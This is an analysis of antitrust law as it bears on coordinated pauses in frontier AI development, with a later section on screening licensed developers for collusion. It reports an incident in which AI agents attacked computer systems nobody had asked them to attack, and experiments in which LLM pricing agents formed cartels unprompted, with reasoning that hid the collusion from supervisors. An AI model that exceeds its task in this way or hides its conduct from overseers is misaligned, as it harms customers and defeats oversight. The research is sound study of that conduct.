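If several AI developers agreed to stop training more powerful models for six months, customers would wait longer for those models than they would under competition. American courts normally condemn such an output restriction outright, as they do price fixing. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) argues that a coordinated pause may be the most valuable safety measure open to the industry, and that it is also the kind of cooperation most likely to raise antitrust concerns.

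### Why safety is a weak defence

The Supreme Court has already rejected a similar argument from engineers. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss prices with a client who had not yet chosen an engineer. When the Justice Department sued, the society said price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous work. In 1978 the Court called this defence "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition benefits the public, and the Court thought making exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the law.

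AI developers could argue that the engineers' rule only kept prices from clients, while a pause after a failed safety test deals with a specific danger. This is a stronger argument than saying that a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from them, since a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer. Courts also sometimes avoid the per se rule when a product could not exist without some agreement among competitors, as when sports teams agree on the rules of a game. Nobody knows whether a court would accept either argument for AI.

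A company's lawyers may advise against a pause even if they expect to win any antitrust suit over it. State attorneys general and customers can sue when the federal government chooses not to, and customers can claim triple damages. If 20 million people pay $20 a month for a chatbot, and a jury decides that a slowdown made it worth 10% less to them, their losses would be $480 million a year, and the company would owe $1.44 billion for each year of the slowdown.

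### Four ways to arrange a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed the most detailed scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Evaluators test each frontier model for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops work on similar models and publishes no related research. The other developers then learn of the failure and pause their own similar work. Work resumes when researchers have studied the danger and the models meet specified safety thresholds.

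There are four versions of the scheme, and Felstead assesses the American antitrust risk of each:

| Version | Why the other developers stop | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders them to | None for obeying the law |
| Voluntary pausing | The public puts pressure on them | Low, because nobody has agreed to anything |
| Mutual auditor | Each has a contract with the same auditor, who tells them to stop | Moderate |
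| Pausing agreement | They have a contract with one another | High, because a court may treat it as an output restriction |

Under the mutual auditor version, developers sign nothing with each other, but each promises to stop when a rival's model fails. Separate contracts may not protect them. In 1939 the Supreme Court found that film distributors had conspired even though each had dealt separately with a cinema chain, because each knew the chain had asked the others to accept the same restrictions. An independent auditor and objective tests would still help the developers argue for the rule of reason.

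Voluntary pausing is legally safer but probably useless. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with catastrophic risks, asked every lab to pause its largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the letter, but no lab paused, as none could be confident that its rivals would stop too.

To get that confidence, developers have to make a firm commitment, let somebody check that they are keeping it and accept a penalty if they are not. Felstead points out that these features also help to prove an illegal agreement. A signed commitment shows what the companies agreed, inspection reports show that they monitored one another, and a penalty shows that the promise was binding. A price cartel needs the same features to stop its members from cheating. A court therefore has to distinguish a good pause from a cartel by what the companies are restricting and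 who controls the restriction, not by how well organised it is.

### The slowdown dispute of 2026

By June 2026 Anthropic had said that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The request was legally safe because a 1961 Supreme Court doctrine allows competitors to lobby a government together.

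Dario Amodei went further on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), which gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that a similar swarm could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months.

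Amodei's plan had three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators the same access that employees have, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not others followed. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Companies would keep training models throughout but would spend more time making them safe.

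The best argument for the plan is that researchers could now use the extra time well. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out a cyberattack and researchers could learn little from studying them. The models of 2026 can do both, and an extra year or two of research on them might greatly reduce the risk from more powerful ones. No company could take that time alone without falling behind its competitors.

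Altman, Musk and Hassabis supported the plan on the day it appeared, but Altman and Amodei disagreed about the law. Amodei wanted the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman welcomed federal safety rules but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law alongside the Justice Department, was suspicious of the plan.

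On 18 September four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic* they allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if they were competing, and that this made subscriptions less valuable. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country, and are seeking triple damages and an injunction. By early December there were no reports of a ruling.

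The subscribers rely almost entirely on public statements. They treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the rivals' replies as acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also do not object to the companies asking for regulation or an exemption. Their strongest point is that private companies should not decide among themselves how much progress the public gets.

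The companies' best defence is that they had not yet agreed on anything definite. Praising a rival's essay does not commit a company to a slower pace, and the public replies set no limit, start date or penalty. Lehane's statement may be more damaging than the replies because it confirmed private discussions. Those discussions were probably lawful if they were about testing methods, but they would be much harder to defend if the companies settled how quickly each would release its next model.

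Other critics worried about who would benefit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial racing was dangerous but questioned whether the industry should police itself. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. President Trump rejected the calls for regulation. When AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, the administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

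A slowdown protects the leading developers if it limits everyone's rate of improvement equally, but a ceiling on capability lets followers catch up. In Epoch AI's mid-2026 scores, the leaders had 161 points and xAI had 149. If every developer had to improve at half its usual speed, xAI would stay 12 points behind for as long as the slowdown lasted. If instead no developer could go above 161, xAI could keep improving at the usual 14 points a year and catch up in about ten months. The authority could also apply a speed limit only to developers at the frontier.

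By November the companies were making more specific proposals. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists their subjects as risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI's self-improvement, and pacing in general.

On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability and raise each limit only after showing their safeguards are good enough. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that they suggested measuring this by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. The idea came from Pachocki.

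Kaplan replied on 4 December in Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, because this can increase capability without improving perplexity.

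Kaplan's last point matters for competition as well as safety. A perplexity limit would hold back a developer whose strength is in predicting text more than one whose strength is in reinforcement learning. Competitors who choose the measure together can therefore pick one that favors some developers over others. If they agreed on the limit without legal backing, they would be agreeing on the quality of their products in unusual detail. A public authority should choose the measure, or preferably several, after hearing from both the developers that would gain and those that would lose.

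### When carmakers cooperated on cleaner exhausts

Cooperation on safety technology can also delay it. In the 1950s, when Los Angeles had severe smog, the big American carmakers agreed through their trade association to share patents on pollution controls royalty-free. Though it looked like a public service, the agreement left each company with little reason to hurry, because its rivals would get any invention free. The Justice Department came to believe that the companies had agreed not to compete on pollution controls at all.

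In January 1969 the department sued the association, General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and American Motors, alleging that they had agreed to install pollution controls only on a date that suited all of them. In 1964, for example, they told California that they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. That June the state approved four devices from independent manufacturers, which under Californian law made such controls compulsory on 1966 models. The carmakers were then able to have their own controls ready for the 1966 models, a year earlier than they had said was possible.

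The companies settled that autumn without admitting anything, so no court tested the allegations. The settlement barred them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and required them to license their existing patents free to anyone who asked. It also restricted joint statements to regulators about emission standards. This last rule is useful for AI too. If five licensees jointly tell an authority that a safeguard is impossible, the authority has nobody else to ask, whereas separate answers might reveal that one of them has nearly built it.

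The European case came half a century later. Diesel cars can clean their exhaust by injecting a liquid called AdBlue, which turns harmful nitrogen oxides into nitrogen and water. A car with a bigger tank can use more of the liquid between refills. Between 2009 and 2014, Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group, including Audi and Porsche, agreed at technical meetings on tank sizes and on how far a car should travel before a refill. Each could then be fairly sure that the others would not compete by cleaning exhausts better than the law required.

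In July 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million and BMW about €373 million, or €875 million in all, for colluding to hold back technical development. Daimler paid nothing because it had revealed the cartel. It was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely on this ground, without any price fixing or division of customers.

The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, none of which stopped a company from building a cleaner car. They could standardise the opening through which drivers add AdBlue, discuss the quality of the liquid, and jointly develop a software platform for dosing it.

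Neither case shows that a pause in AI development would be harmful. The carmakers delayed equipment that protected people, while a pause would delay a product that might endanger them. But AI developers could easily write an agreement that combines a delay justified by safety with one that isn't. They might promise to delay a dangerous model and also agree that none of them would offer expensive extra monitoring before the others were ready.

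### Comparing the legal routes

Governments could make safety agreements lawful in several ways. The quickest is for the antitrust agencies to publish guidance on which agreements they will not challenge. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests reviving guidelines that the Justice Department and FTC issued in 2000 and withdrew in December 2024. Andrew Ferguson, who became the FTC's chairman the following month, had voted against withdrawing them. The agencies have since opened a public inquiry into new guidelines.

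The old guidelines had "safety zones" for agreements among firms with a combined market share of no more than 20%, and for joint research with at least three independent rivals. The leading AI developers' combined share would be far too large for the first. New guidance could add a safety zone for joint testing and accident reports. But the next administration could withdraw that guidance, and it would not bind private plaintiffs, so the *Buist* subscribers could have sued anyway.

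Developers can also ask the Justice Department to review a particular plan. The department may reply that it does not intend to challenge the plan or that it might, or it may decline to say. A review suits an agreement with unusual details, since officials can ask for changes before it starts. Like guidance, a favourable letter does not stop customers from suing.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already gives joint research more protection. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason, and its members can limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses by notifying the government. Joint tests of AI models would probably qualify, but a pause probably would not, because the Act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of a product. Felstead suggests amending the Act to allow time-limited pauses that respond to specific dangers.

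In July 2026 U.S. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced a broader exemption. The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* would let companies share information about serious AI risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of human control. It would also let them agree to delay or limit the training, release or use of AI. Before starting a delay, they would have to send the Justice Department written notice of the specific risk and the scope of the restriction.

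The bill has some good safeguards. A company that claims the exemption must prove that it acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of reducing the risk, though an insubstantial part of the action may serve another purpose. The attorney general could ask a court to stop an agreement likely to increase the overall danger, even if the companies meant well.

But the bill leaves large gaps. Companies would have to give notice but would not need approval, and they could start the pause the same day. The government would have to keep the notice secret, so a newcomer might never learn why its suppliers had all stopped offering a model. Neither the exemption nor the agreements it allows have an expiry date. The bill says its information-sharing exemption does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, but it does not say the same about agreements to delay. A judge would probably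 find that a price agreement failed the exclusive-purpose test, but the drafters could remove the doubt by adding one sentence.

The bill may also give honest developers too little certainty. Almost any slowdown saves the participants money or protects a leader's position, so opponents could always say that safety was not the exclusive purpose. The developers would find out who was right only after a lawsuit. It would be better for an official to decide whether a pause qualifies before it starts, and for the companies to be protected from damages as long as they do only what the official approved.

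American law already contains a model for permitting safety agreements between competitors. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, companies can make voluntary agreements that serve national defence and rely on them to defend against antitrust claims. The government has to sponsor the agreement, the attorney general has to find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve its purpose, and officials attend the meetings. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this procedure in 2020 so that companies could coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic. The procedure is usually used to increase production, so it is unclear whether it could cover an agreement to restrict it.

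The remaining option is a law that orders every developer to stop when a model reaches a set danger level. Developers would then not need to agree with one another, and obeying a legal order is not a conspiracy.

| Route | Could it cover a pause? | Could customers still sue for damages? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency guidance | Only as a statement of how the agencies would judge one | Yes | The next administration can withdraw it |
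| Review of a particular plan | Yes | Yes | It shows only what the Justice Department intends |
| Research-venture law | Not without an amendment | Yes, but normally only for their actual losses | It excludes limits on supply |
| Schiff and Banks's bill | Yes | Yes, if the companies cannot prove their purpose | No approval, publication or expiry |
| Legal duty to stop | Yes | Not for obeying the law | Legislators have to pass it and keep it up to date |

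A legal duty is the best basis for a pause, because it also binds developers that would refuse to join an agreement. Felstead calls it the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term, and the Trump administration's hostility supports that forecast. Until legislators act, guidance should be enough for joint testing and accident reports, but agreements to pause need an exemption with prior approval.

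An American exemption would not protect developers in Europe, where Article 101 would still apply. A licensing treaty should therefore require participating states to recognise the same narrow exception, or to impose the limit themselves so that developers are following the law in each country.

### Conditions for a lawful safety agreement

Suppose a licensee's new model fails a safety test for the ability to carry out cyberattacks without human help, and the licensees want to pause similar work. The exemption should cover only that danger. The agreement would have to name the capability, the test, the score that counts as a failure and the work that must stop. Licensees could suspend training runs likely to produce the same capability, but could not agree to cancel a translation product or build fewer data centres.

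A government authority should approve the pause. In a treaty regime, this would normally be the licensing authority. Because the danger may be urgent, the licensees could stop immediately for 14 days while officials examined the evidence, but they would need written approval to extend the pause. Officials should attend every meeting about the pause and keep a record that competition authorities can read.

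The authority should publish the terms of the pause on the day it starts, including the participants, scope and end date. The authority could withhold instructions for reproducing the attack. Customers and excluded developers would still know that a restriction existed and could challenge it.

Licensees should not exchange prices, sales forecasts or customer lists, or agree on a minimum price for their safest models. Release plans are harder to keep private because each licensee has to know that the others have stopped, but embedded evaluators could confirm this without disclosing anything else.

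People from outside the group should help decide when the pause ends. The panel that advises the authority should include independent safety researchers, customers and smaller developers, with licensees in a minority. Any developer should be able to join the agreement on the same terms. An outsider should also be able to show that it has found a working safeguard, as the independent manufacturers did in California. If the authority's tests confirm this, the licensees should have to adopt that safeguard or an equally good one, and they could no longer use the lack of a safeguard as a reason to prolong the pause.

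The pause should end after 90 days unless the authority renews it, and the licensees should have to prove they still need it. If the authority misses the deadline, the antitrust protection should lapse, because the airlines kept theirs for decades while officials put off a decision. The authority could still use its own safety powers to order that a dangerous model stay switched off, but the licensees would have to stop coordinating. The law that creates the exemption should itself expire after about three years, so that legislators must review how developers have used it before extending it.

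## Detecting collusion after licences are issued

Even if officials attend every meeting about a safety pause, licensees that want to fix prices will do it elsewhere. A competition supervisor will often have to start with prices and sales instead, which competition authorities call screening. A screen is a cheap statistical check that identifies markets worth investigating but does not prove collusion by itself.

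Harrington and Imhof report in *Cartel Screening and Machine Learning* that a screen of South Africa's cement industry gave the authority grounds for a raid. The raid led companies to confess in return for leniency, and convictions followed.

### What a cartel looks like in the data

Cartel prices tend to move less than competitive prices, because a cartel member usually has to consult the others before changing its price, while a competitive firm can change its price whenever that is profitable. The urethane cartel kept its prices steady while the cost of its raw materials swung widely. In the market for frozen perch, the standard deviation of prices was 2.2% of the average price during the cartel and 9.5% afterwards. Costs were also a little steadier during the cartel, but not nearly enough to explain the difference.

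A supervisor of AI licensees could look for four signs:

| Sign | Innocent explanation | Evidence that would help to separate the two |
|---|---|---|
| Prices stop following costs | Chips are scarce, so a lower price would bring no extra sales | Records of unused computing power |
| Prices vary very little | Licensees rarely change list prices but negotiate discounts privately | Invoices showing what customers paid |
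| Market shares stay frozen | Customers have long contracts or find it costly to switch | Bids for new customers, and refusals to bid |
| Release dates match | New chips reached everyone together, or the safety authority approved several models at once | The date each model was ready, and the reason for any delay |

Screens often raise false alarms. Harrington and Imhof describe software that correctly classified 84% of 584 Swiss tenders as rigged or honest. Suppose it is equally accurate for both kinds, and 50 of 1,000 new tenders are rigged. It would flag 42 of the rigged tenders but also 152 honest ones, so nearly four out of five alarms would be false. BIAC, which represents business at the OECD, has good reason to warn against treating parallel prices as proof of wrongdoing.

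A careful cartel can also escape notice. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026) finds that cost-based tests missed much of a construction cartel in the Swiss canton of Ticino because its members ranked their bids in line with their real costs. AI licensees could similarly let the developer with the lowest costs charge the lowest price while they all overcharged.

### Five licensees with flat prices

Suppose five equal licensees each charge $10 per million tokens, which cost them $6 to serve. Over the next six months, the cost of equal performance falls by 72%, to about $1.70, assuming costs fall at the rate Epoch AI estimates for prices. If no licensee changes its price, the profit on each million tokens rises from $4 to about $8.30.

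One of them could cut its price to $8 and still make $6.30. If total sales stayed the same, it would make more profit overall once its market share rose from 20% to about 26%. The supervisor should find out why none of them tried cutting its price.

The regulator should first ask for each licensee's own costs, because Epoch AI's estimate follows the cheapest models on the market, and a licensee still running an old model on old chips may have saved much less. Next it should ask for invoices, in case large customers were getting discounts, and for hourly records of chip use, in case there was no spare capacity.

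If there were spare chips but no discounts, the supervisor should ask for the documents behind the pricing decisions. A memo in which a licensee predicts that rivals would match any cut points to tacit collusion. Messages between licensees promising not to cut would be evidence of a cartel.

Flat prices do occur without any known collusion, as in Zhu's price index for early 2026, when computing power was scarce.

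Changes in quality make the comparison harder. If a licensee replaces its model with one that needs half as many tokens for the same job, its customers pay half as much even though the listed price per token has not changed. The result also depends on the test used. *The Price of Progress* cites estimates that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another, which is equivalent to falls of 80% and 44% over six months. The supervisor should therefore repeat its calculation with several kinds of task before accusing anyone.

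### Getting somebody to confess

Under a leniency programme, only the first cartel member to confess escapes punishment. The American policy for companies took effect in 1993, and the European Union adopted its own soon afterwards, according to Competition Policy International (2019).

These programmes work by making cartel members fear that another member will confess first. Suppose a licensee expects to make another $500 million from a cartel if everyone keeps quiet, but to pay a $2 billion penalty if another member confesses first. It does better by confessing once it thinks the chance of another member doing so is above 20%. A raid can push its estimate past that point even if investigators find very little.

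The effectiveness of leniency is hard to measure because nobody can count hidden cartels. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) tested a model of cartel behaviour against 20 years of American cartel cases. The results were consistent with leniency both exposing more cartels and discouraging new ones. However, a company may be more willing to join a cartel if it knows it can get out without a fine. By 2019 competition lawyers and economists were debating an apparent fall in leniency applications, which could mean that there were fewer cartels or that members had become less willing to confess.

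Leniency may fail when a government directs the firm. To seek leniency, a state-backed licensee would have to expose its own government. That government could replace the firm's managers or prosecute them for talking, as Canada could under its uranium regulations. A licensee that expects its government to block foreign investigators also has less to fear from staying silent.

A treaty could help by requiring every participating state to honour the same grant of leniency, and by forbidding states to revoke a licence because its holder confessed. One private member could then expose a cartel that included several state-backed firms. If governments directed all the members, probably none would come forward.

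An employee might reveal collusion. Leaked documents did much to expose the uranium cartel. A reward of 5% of a $2 billion penalty would be $100 million, enough to make up for a lost career. It might also tempt people to invent evidence, so the supervisor should pay only after it has proved the case. Employees would need a lawful way to hand over evidence about prices even if it was in secret technical files, and the supervisor would need staff with clearance to read those files.

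Licensees should also have to record every contact with one another, including contact through shared auditors, investors and AI agents. They could still meet secretly, but an unrecorded meeting would break the rules even if the supervisor could not prove what they discussed.

Records of agents' messages may be especially useful. In *Emergent price fixing by LLM auction agents*, models from every major developer traded in a simulated market with an optional chat channel. Their instructions were to maximise profit and did not mention collusion. The models repeatedly used the channel to form cartels, and one proposed, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle".

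### Pricing software that colludes without messages

Other experiments gave pricing software no way to communicate. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested simple programs that learn by trial and error. Two programs repeatedly chose among 15 prices, each using data on what both had charged in the previous round. On a scale where 0% is the competitive profit and 100% is a monopolist's, their profits reached 70 to 90%, depending on how they learned.

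When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and both then gradually returned to the high price. Programs without memory could not punish a price cut and made only modest extra profits. The high prices therefore did not result only from a failure to learn how to compete.

Those programs typically needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, but language models need far fewer. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for 300 rounds, with 21 runs for each of two sets of instructions. Both sets asked for long-run profit, but one also mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. Agents given that set charged less than the others, though still more than they would have under competition. The others earned close to a monopolist's profit. The researchers also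 went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, which made the agent charge more. The main results held with the newer GPT-5.2.

Adding sellers usually helps. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested up to five agents running the same language model:

| Sellers | Share of possible extra profit (Calvano and colleagues) | Price above the competitive level (Keppo and colleagues) |
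|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 22% |
| 3 | 64% | 36% |
| 4 | 56% | 11% |
| 5 | Not tested | 3% |

The result depends heavily on which model sets the prices, so these figures don't establish that five licensees would be safe. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, October 2026) reports on markets with four sellers, using the cheapest models from four developers. It covers 11 combinations of models, each run 20 times for 200 rounds. Four Claude agents captured 79% of the possible extra profit and four Gemini agents 72%, compared with 24% for DeepSeek. GPT agents captured none because they charged even more than a monopolist would and lost sales, so customers did not benefit.

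With one agent from each developer, the average extra profit was close to zero. If each licensee set prices with its own model, that variety might protect customers. But it is not a reliable safeguard, since two Gemini and two Claude agents in one market captured 92%.

The prices agents set also depend on what information they have. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) found that agents could sustain high prices when they saw their rivals' past prices and set a new price every round. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits, and updated their pricing only periodically, moved towards competitive prices when they faced each other. Keppo and colleagues likewise found that giving one of two agents less data about its rival cut the price increase from 22% to 7%.

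These markets were all simulated, with no new entrants and no managers to overrule the software. The results show that licensees' pricing agents could collude, but not how often they would.

### When there is no agreement to prosecute

A licensee could install one of these agents in good faith. Fish and colleagues point out that a merchant might ask ChatGPT whether it would collude, get a firm no, and end up with collusive prices anyway. If each firm chose its software separately, there may be no agreement or coordination to punish under competition law. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues warn in *Protecting consumers from collusive prices due to AI* (2020) that this could open "a backdoor through which firms could collude lawfully".

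A licensing treaty can close some of this gap with a licence condition. Before a licensee let software set its prices, the supervisor would test that software in a simulated market against the other licensees' agents. If prices stayed well above the competitive level, the supervisor could order a change to the software without proving that the licensees had agreed to collude. It should fine a licensee only for ignoring the order or for designing the software to collude.

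The test must include the instructions, memory and market data that the licensee will actually use, because each can change the result. Telling the agents not to collude is not enough. Lee describes an experiment by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues in which such an instruction did not reduce collusion but outside enforcement did. The supervisor cannot rely on the agents' written reasoning either, as Lee and Park (2026) found with nine models in *Faithful yet Collusive*.

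The treaty could also bar pricing agents from using rivals' prices. The rule would have to bind every licensee, because Bichler and colleagues found that when only one of two agents could see its rival's prices, that agent could set a high price for the other to undercut slightly, and both prices could stay above cost. Managers could still read rivals' published prices and adjust the software by hand, so the supervisor would also need a record of those changes.

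### Who should do the checking

The safety authority would have useful evidence if it also policed collusion, because its inspectors will already know how many chips each licensee has and when each model was ready. But it depends on licensees to report accidents and explain their research, and they will be less open with an agency that might use what they say to fine them for price fixing. It may also prefer a few cooperative developers that release models slowly, because they are easier to inspect.

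The Department of Transportation let its review of the airline fare conferences' antitrust immunity stall for more than a decade, and reviews of licensed AI developers could stall in the same way.

A competition authority would be a better choice, because it does not need the licensees' goodwill to do its main job. Many competition authorities already have the skills. Most of the 16 that sent written contributions to a 2022 OECD meeting used cartel screens or intended to, according to PYMNTS. The safety authority should have to give the competition authority its records of chip use, release dates and contacts between licensees. But it should keep accident reports out of cartel cases, so that licensees have no extra reason to hide accidents.

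A national authority might still protect its own country's developer. The treaty should therefore create a joint competition office and give most of the seats on its board to states without a licensee, because their citizens pay the prices and they have no national champion to defend. Governments withheld evidence in the uranium case, so each licensee should also have to keep copies of its pricing and contact records in another participating state, where the office could read them without the home government's permission.
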